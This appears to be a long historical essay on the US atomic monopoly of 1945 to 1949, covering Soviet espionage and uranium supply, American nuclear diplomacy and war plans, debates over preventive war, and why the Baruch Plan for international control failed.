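The bombing of Hiroshima revealed one of the most valuable secrets, that an atomic bomb was possible. As Ord explains, any government that started a bomb programme before August 1945 risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. After that, governments knew that enough effort would succeed.

The Soviet Union had received good information about the bomb for years but had acted on it with little urgency. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, describes its response in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). In 1941, a British government committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, and its report reached Moscow through a spy that October. Nobody acted on it, because the German army was approaching the city and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small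 project a year later. In May 1945, the project's leaders were asking for 400 more staff, and the work was still essentially confined to laboratories. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned the project into a crash programme.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, a physicist's account of how it had made the bomb. Groves had commissioned the report because thousands of scientists were about to leave the project and were bound to talk. Once an official account was in print, he could prosecute anyone who revealed more. The report described how to separate uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. It left out implosion, the technique of setting off plutonium by squeezing it from all sides with explosives.

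Ord thinks the book would have greatly helped most countries but gave the Soviets little new information, since spies had already supplied much of its contents. They used it mainly to check the spies' reports. However, the first printing mentioned that a buildup of waste products had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from working. The Americans deleted this sentence from the next edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two realised that the problem was important. The Russian translation restored the sentence.

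### What the spies passed on

Soviet agents sent home about 10,000 pages on the bomb, by one Soviet estimate that Ord cites. Some of the most useful material arrived in the spring of 1943, when Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, learned that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. They had calculated that such a reactor would need fuel enriched in uranium-235. Once they knew that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, they soon worked out for themselves that they could do the same by spacing lumps of it through the moderator.

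The design of the bomb reached the Soviets later, in 1945, when Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, sent a very detailed account of the implosion bomb. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), in a summary of Holloway's book on the Soviet bomb, credits him with the key information on implosion. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, had also described the implosion bomb, and a machinist named David Greenglass passed on details of the explosive charges that squeeze the plutonium. None of the three seems to have known about the others' spying. Historians did not identify a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, until 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). The Americans therefore did not know during the monopoly how much the spies had passed on, and even Groves, who knew most about the spying,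 apparently left it out of his forecasts.

### German uranium and German specialists

In May 1945 the Soviet atomic project had only seven tons of uranium oxide, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov 2000). That month about 40 Soviet atomic scientists, some dressed as secret police colonels, were searching Germany for equipment, experts and ore.

Kurchatov thought that uranium found in Germany had saved the Soviet project a year. The physicists Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin learned from a factory's records that a German company had shipped several hundred tons of uranium to an unknown destination. A manager told Soviet counterintelligence interrogators that it was in a town called Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. In the tenth one they searched, Khariton and Kikoin found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide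 in barrels at a leather tannery. In all, the searchers sent home about 300 tons of uranium compounds. This was enough to start both the first Soviet experimental reactor, which needed 46 tons of uranium, and the first plutonium production reactor, which needed 150.

German specialists made a smaller difference. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) estimates that a group under the chemist Nikolaus Riehl advanced Soviet production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months. It finds no direct German contribution to bomb design or plutonium production. Other Germans worked on separating uranium-235, but the 1949 bomb used plutonium, so their work probably did little to shorten the monopoly.

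### Stalin's mobilisation

In January 1946, Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the western part of the country. Even so, more than 600,000 people were working on the project by 1951, as Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The Manhattan Project had employed a little over 125,000 at its peak. The figures are not quite comparable, since the Soviet one dates from two years after the first Soviet test and about half of the people it counts were searching for or mining uranium, mostly in eastern Germany.

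Many of the workers were forced labourers. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes a secret network of labour camps that the Soviet government set up for the atomic project. Prisoners mined uranium in Central Asia, and The New York Review of Books quotes Holloway as writing that very few of them ever went free.

Gordin thinks Stalin's use of force explains why Groves was so wrong. Groves correctly identified the obstacles as a shortage of uranium, ruined industry and the needs of civilians, but he assumed the Soviet economy would operate under roughly normal conditions. Stalin could ignore civilians, strip factories from Eastern Europe and send prisoners down the mines. He could not force physicists to understand a bomb faster, so the forecasts based on the physics were more accurate.

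### The hold on uranium

The leaders of the Soviet project worried most about getting uranium, which the Americans and British had deliberately made harder to obtain. In 1944 the two countries created the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium ore around the world, and the following year they obtained exclusive rights from Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had the richest known deposits. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project paid tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. American troops also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area of Germany they were about to hand over to the Soviets.

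In a secret letter in December 1945, Groves, the Trust's chairman, wrote that it controlled 97 percent of the uranium output of countries that were already producing it. Gordin gives this figure as the Trust's share of all the world's known uranium. For low-grade deposits that someone might develop over ten years or more regardless of cost, Groves put the Trust's share at only 35 percent, with the rest in Russia and Argentina. He told his superiors that complete control was impossible. He also wrote that the Soviets probably could not use their own ore unless they completely disregarded the cost of production, which Stalin did.

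High-grade ore was more than half uranium, while Soviet miners often had to work with ore containing 1 or 2 percent, which made mining slow and expensive but still possible. In 1946 the Soviets discovered large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany, which became their main early source. People had thought uranium was rare largely because few had looked for it. The Trust's hold delayed the Soviet bomb, but nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how long the delay was. Kurchatov's view that the German uranium saved a year suggests that the shortage could easily have delayed the Soviets by another year or more.

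### How much time did espionage save?

Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Burr gives that range, and Ord reports that Richard Rhodes, who wrote histories of the atomic and hydrogen bombs, prefers two years. Rhodes's main reason is that spies told Moscow about plutonium in March 1943, when it would otherwise have learned of it only in August 1945. Holloway is more cautious about the spies' importance and thinks Soviet physicists were good enough to build a bomb without them, though more slowly.

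Rhodes's argument probably gives too much weight to the early news about plutonium. The Soviets could not take full advantage of their 29-month head start, because until the summer of 1945 they had far too little uranium for even an experimental reactor. The implosion design may have helped them more. Developing it was one of the hardest parts of the Manhattan Project, and Ord doubts that the Americans could have finished it in time without three particular experts. Soviet scientists could test and copy a design that worked while other people built the reactors.

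If the usual estimate is right, without spies the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in 1950 or 1951, and the monopoly would have lasted five or six years. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz had all forecast about 1951 without allowing for espionage, so their forecasts may have been better than the actual test date suggests. The CIA's forecast of mid-1953 would still have been too late.

### Knowledge leaked, but factories did not

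Spies could give the Soviet Union the results of American research, but most of the cost of the first bombs was in industrial plants. According to Ord's breakdown of the Manhattan Project's budget, 60 percent went to the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, mainly for separating uranium-235, and 20 percent went to Hanford. Los Alamos and the rest of the research received 8 percent. Even with the research results, the Soviet Union still had to mine its own ore and build its own reactors.

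From the start of a full-scale effort to the first test, the Americans needed about three years and the Soviets four, although the Soviets knew from the beginning that a bomb would work and soon had a detailed description of one. According to Gordin, no country has built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project took.

Britain took longer still, testing its first bomb in 1952, seven years after Trinity. Its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and brought home much of the necessary knowledge, but after the United States ended the partnership in 1946, Britain had to make its own plutonium. A shortage of money also slowed the British, and they never treated the bomb as urgently as Stalin did.

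## What did the United States do with its atomic monopoly, and why not more?

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan within four weeks of the Trinity test and has not used one in war since. For the rest of its monopoly, the bomb mainly allowed it to protect Western Europe without a large army. Its attempts to win concessions from the Soviet Union achieved little. Until 1949, it had far fewer bombs than most people imagined.

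### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

American leaders intended from the start to use the bomb. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in 1944 that they could use it against Japan, and Roosevelt asked Groves whether he was prepared to bomb Germany too. In *The Foundations of a New World Order*, the political scientist Mark Bell compares Hiroshima with the deadliest conventional raid of the war, in which 279 planes killed about 83,600 people in Tokyo in March 1945. A single plane killed a comparable number in Hiroshima on 6 August. Another bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki three days later, and the army was preparing to drop one on Tokyo when Japan surrendered.

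Truman said he had used the bomb to end the war without an invasion. Some historians, most famously Gar Alperovitz, have argued that Japan was already close to surrender and that Truman's real purpose was to impress the Soviets. American officials were certainly thinking about the Soviets. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the bomb and American economic aid gave the United States a "royal straight flush" against them. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July 1945, thought the bomb might make the Soviets "more manageable" in Eastern Europe. Roosevelt had promised Stalin territory and a naval base in return for joining the war against Japan, and Truman hoped the Japanese would give up "before Russia comes in".

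Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, concludes that Truman used the bomb mainly to make Japan surrender. The advantage he expected over Stalin was a secondary reason that confirmed his decision. Bell reports that most scholars agree. The timing supports this view. Roosevelt planned to use the bomb while the Soviet Union was still a valued ally, so rivalry with Moscow explains the hurry to use it better than the decision itself.

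The United States gained from hurrying, because Japan surrendered before Soviet troops could reach its main islands and the United States could occupy the country alone. When Soviet forces prepared to land on Hokkaido, the northernmost main island, Truman objected firmly and Stalin dropped the plan. Keeping Soviet troops out of the occupation was probably the largest gain the United States made over the Soviet Union during the monopoly, though American control of the seas around Japan may have mattered as much as the bomb.

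### Pressure on Moscow

Byrnes hoped the bomb would help him when the allied foreign ministers met in London in September 1945. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) repeats a story that Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to stop stalling or he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Molotov took a hard line anyway. According to Holloway, Stalin feared that any concession would look weak and invite more demands, so he adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". The bomb made the Soviet Union more cautious about war but less willing to compromise.

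Holloway writes that Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union. After his presidency, Truman said he had threatened to use the bomb to force Soviet troops out of Iran, where they had stayed longer than Stalin had promised. The troops did leave in 1946, but given Holloway's account, Truman's story is poor evidence that such threats worked.

The United States used the bomb most openly in diplomacy during the Berlin crisis. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied. In July, at Britain's request, the United States announced that it was sending two squadrons of "atomic capable" B-29 bombers to British bases, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs. The B-29s that could do so stayed in the United States on 24-hour alert. Truman had said that it was no time to be "juggling an atomic bomb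 around".

The blockade continued for about ten more months, while American and British planes made over 200,000 flights to supply the city. The bombers may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the supply planes, but he may never have meant to. In October the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, advised that going to war over Berlin would be unwise and urged the government to consider leaving the city.

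### A cheap defence for Western Europe

The monopoly was more useful as a substitute for soldiers. American military personnel fell from over 12 million in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and military spending fell to about a sixth of its wartime level. Meanwhile, the United States was taking on responsibility for defending Western Europe, a commitment it formalized in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. If the Soviet army invaded, American planners expected to lose most of the continent, then bomb Soviet cities while the United States rearmed. They thought Stalin would realize he would eventually lose such a war, and so not start one.

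In 1947 James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, argued that sea power, industry and sole possession of the bomb allowed the United States to spend less on its forces and more on Europe's recovery, which he called "a calculated risk". He described the years before any rival could attack with weapons of mass destruction as "our years of opportunity". The Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Western Europe, cost about $130 billion in 2016 money. Bell thinks the monopoly also made it safer for the United States to sponsor sabotage and resistance groups in Eastern Europe, since Stalin was unlikely to respond with war. The government cut back some of these operations as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

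It is hard to tell how much of this policy depended on the bomb. Bell acknowledges that the United States came out of the war with three times the Soviet Union's economic output, and that its foreign policy would have changed in important ways even without atomic weapons. But without them, it would have had to choose between a large peacetime army and a smaller role in Europe.

### An arsenal in pieces

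In 1993 the United States declassified the size of its early stockpile. The table combines the Department of Energy's figures (1993) with Bell's list of how many bombs American war plans required.

| Year | Bombs built | Bombs in the stockpile | Bombs required by the war plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 | |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 | 34, on 24 cities (plan Broiler) |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 | 133, on 70 cities (plan Trojan) |
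| 1949 | 123 | 170 | 220, on 104 cities (plan Offtackle) |

Published figures differ. Battle puts the number of bombs in the Trojan plan at 147, and NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, an unofficial estimate, puts the stockpile at 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. Timing may explain part of the difference between the 1948 stockpile figures, since NRDC counts at the end of each year and Battle's figure of about 50 is for June. Even on NRDC's higher figures, the stockpile did not match the then-current war plan until the end of 1949, after the Soviet test.

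None of these bombs was ready to drop. The military had to store them in parts, according to James Abrahamson, who has written about the army's first bomb-assembly teams. The batteries took a day to charge and needed recharging after three days. The plutonium core gave off enough heat to soften the surrounding explosives within hours, so the team had to insert it shortly before take-off. A part that started the chain reaction lost half its strength about every four months. At first, scientists needed about a week to assemble one bomb, and many of them went home after the war. The army didn't form its own assembly unit until August 1946. The unit held its first major exercise in November 1947, when it assembled six bombs at an airfield in Utah.

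The air force also had few planes that could deliver them. In 1947, according to Battle, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, had 22 B-29s that could carry atomic bombs. A B-29 could not fly from the United States to a Soviet target and back, so the planners needed airfields in Britain, Egypt and Okinawa. The area around Cairo and Suez had one suitable runway, and the air force classed Britain's few 6,000-foot runways as "inadequate for the B-29". Planners quietly accepted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions. Information on many targets was old or wrong, and the United States had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949.

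Conditions improved slowly after General Curtis LeMay took over the command in October 1948. Only 44 percent of its aircraft were fit for combat in 1949. In early 1950 a Pentagon evaluation group found that the command could support only a third of the flights in the Offtackle plan. The group expected it to lose half its bombers in a daytime attack and a third at night.

### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 Forrestal asked for a study of what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. Six officers from the three services delivered it in May 1949. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) assumed that every bomb in the Trojan plan would reach its target and that the attacks on 70 cities would take about 30 days.

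The 1949 Harmon Report estimated that a planned atomic attack on the Soviet Union could kill as many as 2.7 million people and cause 4 million other casualties. Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 percent, with oil refining hit hardest, but it could recover unless further attacks followed. The report predicted that the Soviet government would not surrender or lose control of its people. Most of them would become more willing to fight, because the bombing would seem to confirm Soviet propaganda about foreign powers. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though shortages of fuel and equipment would gradually weaken them.

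The officers still recommended preparing to use as many bombs as possible early in a war, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed with the report but regarded its psychological findings as informed opinion. The forecast of Soviet advances was also uncertain, because the intelligence committee that supplied it did not know how large the planned atomic attacks were. But the assumption that every bomb would reach its target was very optimistic, so a real offensive would have done less damage and been even less likely to make Stalin surrender.

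The Joint Chiefs built this conclusion into Offtackle. According to Holloway, they expected the Western allies to lose most of Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union, and eventually invade the continent as they had in 1944. Soviet planners seem to have expected much the same.

The American monopoly ended before the United States had built enough bombs for a decisive advantage. Abrahamson cites an estimate from the late 1940s that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs. The American stockpile passed that number in 1951, six years after Trinity and two years after the first Soviet test.

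### The case for preventive war

Some people wanted the United States to act before it lost the monopoly. Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* sets out their main argument, that a war in the 1940s, with a few crude atomic bombs on one side, might have prevented a later war in which both sides used hydrogen bombs.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made an early version of this argument. He thought the United States could use its temporary superiority to insist that every other country disarm. If the Soviet Union refused, he thought a one-sided war would be better than a later war between two atomic powers. Blackwell explains in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of Quester's book, that Russell mainly wanted to make another world war impossible, preferably through a world government. Russell doubted that the Americans would use their superiority this way, because he thought they had too much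 respect for international justice.

Quester's list of advocates also includes Churchill, Groves, LeMay, Szilard and the mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the implosion bomb. Von Neumann reportedly asked why not bomb the Soviets today, if others proposed to do it tomorrow.

Military officers tended to present preventive war as defence. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that a country commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy another, so attacking that force first is self-defence (quoted in Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs bracketed these paragraphs when they sent the report to Truman and told him that the decision was political.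 Forrestal explained that the proposed law would make it the president's duty, after consulting the cabinet, to order an atomic strike to prevent an atomic attack.

Much of the board's report concerned an enemy already getting ready to attack, though Gentile treats it as support for preventive war. Anderson's argument went further, since it would justify bombing a country for building up its forces. Truman accepted neither as policy, and he wrote in his memoirs that you don't "prevent" anything by war "except peace".

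The boldest public statements came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech. Soon afterwards Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force removed him from his post.

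By then the government had considered preventive war and rejected it. Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the team that wrote NSC-68, a secret strategy paper, between February and April 1950. According to the chapter "NSC-68" in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought war had become considerably more likely since the previous autumn. The paper warned that by 1954 or 1955 the Soviets could be strong enough for a surprise atomic attack on the United States. It nevertheless rejected preventive war, arguing that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviets surrender and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Nitze's team instead recommended a rapid build-up of all the armed forces. They also opposed any promise not to use atomic weapons first, because America's allies would take it as a sign that the United States was abandoning them.

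### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs is enough to explain American restraint until about 1948. With 13 bombs and 22 planes to carry them, the United States could have destroyed a few cities but not defeated the Soviet Union. The shortage doesn't explain American restraint in 1950 and 1951, when the United States had 300 to 400 bombs and the Soviet Union had a handful. Holloway finds that Truman did not seriously consider using atomic bombs even in Korea. Good targets were scarce there, attacks on Chinese cities would have widened the war, and America's allies were strongly opposed.

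The danger to Western Europe was a more lasting restraint. In 1948, by Battle's figures, the Soviet Union and its allies had 250 divisions in Europe, while the West had fewer than 20. Many of the Soviet divisions were well below full strength, but American planners still expected them to overrun the continent. An ultimatum to Stalin would therefore have endangered the countries the United States most wanted to protect.

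Secrecy explains the poor state of American preparations better than it explains restraint. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the bombs from the army at the start of 1947 and told few officers how many there were. Even Truman learned the true figure only in 1947, and a witness said he "looked grim and gray". Battle reports that Broiler assumed at least 100 bombs when the commission had about 50. Planners who overestimated the stockpile had less reason to be cautious.

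Civilian custody prevented any general from starting an atomic war on his own, but it could not restrain Truman, who kept the decision for himself. In his diary he had called the bomb "the most terrible thing ever discovered", and he did not want to use it again.

Quester's own explanation, as Blackwell summarises it, is that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. The United States had just destroyed two cities and was planning to destroy 70 more, but those plans assumed that the Soviet Union would attack first. Americans objected much more to starting a war than to bombing civilians once they were in one. The advocates of preventive war seem to have understood this, since they worked hard to describe an attack as self-defence.

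Many American leaders also believed it was safe to wait. *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly* (Freedman, 1983) describes general confidence that American resources would overwhelm any enemy once the country decided to fight. In 1947 Eisenhower told the government that the Soviets would not start a war within five years except by mistake. When the armed services asked for $29 billion for fiscal year 1950, Truman held them to about half that, partly because he feared rearming would provoke the Soviet Union.

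Fear of the Soviet Union was a reason to wait for more bombs, because anyone who thought the Soviet army could conquer Europe in weeks had good reason to doubt that a dozen bombs would stop it. There was less reason to want a war if one thought the Soviet Union was weak enough to defeat at once. Waiting would have made sense if the monopoly had lasted until 1953, as the CIA expected.

Until 1949, military weakness and reluctance to strike first both discouraged the United States from using its bombs, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. Truman did not use atomic bombs in the Korean War, even though he had far more of them than his enemies and was already fighting a war that was going badly. This suggests that reluctance alone would have been enough to prevent their use before 1949.

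### Could the United States have dominated the world?

The best argument that the United States could have done more starts with its partly deliberate choice to build few bombs. In August 1945 Groves's staff expected to have about three new bombs a month. At that rate the United States would have had around 50 by the end of 1946, but it had 9. It had sent its soldiers home, let scientists leave Los Alamos and cut military spending by five-sixths. When production became a priority, the number of new bombs rose from 4 in 1947 to 123 in 1949.

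A country that meant to use its monopoly would also have kept its wartime air force and bases. It would have faced an exhausted Soviet Union that had no atomic bombs and few jet fighters. It would have needed only to convince Stalin that it would go on bombing until he gave in, as Japan had after two bombs, and it could have done that without destroying the Soviet Union.

However, Japan is a misleading comparison. It had already lost its navy, its cities were in ruins, an American blockade was cutting off its supplies, and the Soviet Union had just joined the war against it. Stalin's government had survived far heavier losses in the war against Germany, and Stalin grew more stubborn under pressure. Fifty bombs is fewer than half the number in the Trojan plan, and the Harmon committee thought that plan would not bring surrender even if every bomb reached its target.

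The low production was only partly a choice. The Hanford reactors were developing faults, and Abrahamson reports that for a time the government expected to have to shut down part of the plant. The American public would probably not have accepted another long mobilisation. In January 1946 thousands of soldiers rioted because they were not going home fast enough. The bombers would also have needed British bases, and Britain had strong reason to refuse, since a Soviet army on the Channel coast would have been within easy reach of London.

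If Stalin had accepted an ultimatum to stop his atomic programme, the United States would have had to check that he complied. American analysts could not work out how far the programme had progressed even when they had a source at a factory that supplied it. Inspectors with free access would have done better, but Stalin would have had strong reasons to obstruct them. Britain and eventually many other countries could also build bombs, so the United States would have had to police its allies too. Blackwell notes that Quester himself thought a preventive war would fall well short of a permanent solution.

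The United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage with the forces it kept between 1945 and 1949. If it had stayed fully mobilised, it could probably have won a long war against the Soviet Union by the early 1950s. In that war, millions of people would have died and the Soviet Union would probably have occupied much of Western Europe. After winning, the United States would have had to govern or supervise a sixth of the world's land while stopping every other industrial country from building a bomb.

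## Why did the Baruch Plan fail to put the monopoly under international control?

The United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly. In November 1945, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to draft a plan. The talks failed within a year. The United States would not scrap its bombs until controls were working, and the Soviet Union would not open its territory to inspectors while the United States had bombs. Stalin had probably also decided to build his own bomb whatever the Americans offered.

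### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 Secretary of State Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose. The committee gave the job to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist, and the other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. In March they finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

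The consultants unanimously rejected their first idea, which was for countries to promise not to make bombs and for inspectors to check. The same mines, factories and reactors could supply either power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with its uranium. A single plant for separating uranium-235 would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to watch people as well as meters. Few good scientists would want such dreary work, and less able inspectors might not recognise a new kind of factory. Governments would also suspect each other of cheating, which would give each a reason to cheat first.

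The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from countries altogether. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, which can be turned into bomb fuel with the help of uranium. It would run the mines, the refineries, the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. The Authority would license countries and companies to use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually generate electricity.

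This would make cheating much easier to spot. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be illegal, whatever its owner meant to do with it. Inspectors would not have to find out where all the uranium went, as they would if countries could mine it for peaceful purposes. The Authority's inspectors would also be better informed, because many of them would be scientists and engineers doing its research.

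The licensed power stations depended on a doubtful technical idea. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that nobody could use it in a bomb without building a large plant to purify it. They thought a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and it never worked as hoped.

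The consultants wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries so that no one country had an advantage, rather than rely on guards to protect the plants from the countries around them. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know immediately and could seize the plants on their own territory. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan to the United Nations, estimated that a country could make a bomb about 12 months after seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The scheme would therefore have replaced the American monopoly with a world in which several countries were about a year away from a bomb.

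The change would happen in stages. The Authority would first survey and take control of the world's uranium and thorium, then take over the production plants, and finally begin research on explosives. The United States would release its secrets in the same order. Acheson's committee thought the first disclosures might save a capable rival as much as a year. It also stressed that the United States could keep making bombs after the Authority opened and would decide for itself when to stop. If the scheme collapsed halfway, the bombs and most of the plants would still be in the United States. The consultants meant this to reassure Americans, but it gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse.

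### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the negotiations, describes how Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and insisted on changing their plan. He presented his own version on 14 June 1946 in a speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

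Baruch's main addition was to have the treaty set penalties for possessing a bomb, separating material for one, seizing a plant or obstructing the Authority. The five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could normally veto any action against themselves, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto in atomic matters. He also left more of the mining and refining to private companies. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share everything it knew, but only after the controls were working and the penalties were in place.

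Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons immediately and work out the controls afterwards.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority, with more private mining and refining | National governments |
| Who would punish violators | Not settled | The United Nations, with no veto | Each country, under its own laws |
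| When the United States would give up its bombs | At a stage to be negotiated | After controls were working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Neither side could easily accept the other's terms. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, responded by listing earlier weapons bans that countries had broken, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report of the debate.

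### The end of the talks

The delegates spent much of the summer arguing about the veto. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. But Baruch had told the public that the issue was essential, and he had left himself little room to compromise.

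The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that Gromyko told a committee at the end of July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation could guarantee control. He also denied that the Soviet Union wanted to leave punishment entirely to individual countries. The Security Council could impose sanctions, he said, but the Soviet Union would have kept its veto there.

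Stalin followed the talks closely. His foreign minister, Molotov, cabled him in October about a speech calling for general disarmament and a ban on atomic weapons. In November, Molotov suggested adding a control body that the Security Council would set up. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of these cables, cautions that the two men did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

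On 31 December 1946, the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent. OSTI's *International Control*, part of the US Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project, calls it a dead letter by early 1947. That year even Oppenheimer asked the American delegate to withdraw from the talks. In 1948 most of the commission's members supported an American proposal to suspend its work. The General Assembly replaced the commission with a Disarmament Commission in January 1952, more than two years after the first Soviet test.

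### Who would give up protection first?

The two governments had a commitment problem. Even if both preferred a completed agreement to an arms race, neither could credibly promise to finish the process after the other had made its main concession.

In a simple two-stage example, the Soviet Union opens its mines and laboratories to inspectors in one stage, and the United States scraps its bombs in the other. Each government scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 4. The scores are invented, and only the incentives they create matter.

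| Outcome | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement, and an arms race | 2 | 2 |
| Both complete the agreement | 3 | 3 |
| The Soviet Union opens its sites, then the United States keeps its bombs | 4 | 0 |
| The United States scraps its bombs, then the Soviet Union keeps its sites closed | 0 | 4 |

Under the American order, the Soviet Union moves first by opening its sites. The United States can then score 3 by scrapping its bombs or 4 by keeping them, so it would keep them. The Soviet Union foresees this and refuses to start. Under the Soviet order, the United States moves first, and it refuses because it foresees that it would lose its bombs and get nothing. Either way, both governments score 2 when they could have scored 3.

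Trust could solve the problem, but it would take a lot. If the Soviet Union thought the United States would follow through with probability p, opening Soviet sites would have an expected payoff of 3p. That is better than the arms race payoff of 2 only if p is more than two-thirds.

Wallace made much the same criticism of the Baruch Plan in 1946. He said the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal both before the United States gave up any of its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could learn where the Soviet mines were and then abandon the plan. Even before Baruch, the consultants had put the survey of raw materials first, because the Authority could not control uranium until it knew where the uranium was.

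Smaller steps would have helped. Suppose the two governments divided each concession into ten equal parts and took turns. If one stopped, they would return to the arms race with only a tenth of the advantage, so the one that stopped would score 2.2 and the other 1.8. Stopping would then be worse than finishing, which is worth 3. To move first, a government would need to believe only that the other had a one in six chance of completing the agreement.

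The real concessions were hard to divide this way. The United States could have stopped making bombs early and scrapped its stockpile one bomb at a time, but it could also have hidden a few. Those few would have been worth far more than their share of the stockpile if no other country had any. The Soviet Union could not have taken back a map of its mines after handing it over, and even a partial map would have helped American bombers.

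Punishment would also solve the problem in the example if it made a government that stopped early lose more than one point. Baruch had roughly this in mind, but nobody could punish the only country with atomic bombs, so his penalties would have restrained the Soviet Union much more than the United States.

### Was the monopoly a weak bargaining position?

Some Americans thought their country had little to bargain with. In early 1946, the political scientist William Fox argued in *International Control of Atomic Weapons* that the monopoly might even be a weakness in negotiations. Other countries already had some protection, he wrote, because the only country with the bomb was tired of war and not aggressive. A treaty that only stopped anyone else from making bombs would give them almost nothing. To interest them, the United States would have to reduce its stockpile, share it or hand it over,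 and perhaps destroy its factories too.

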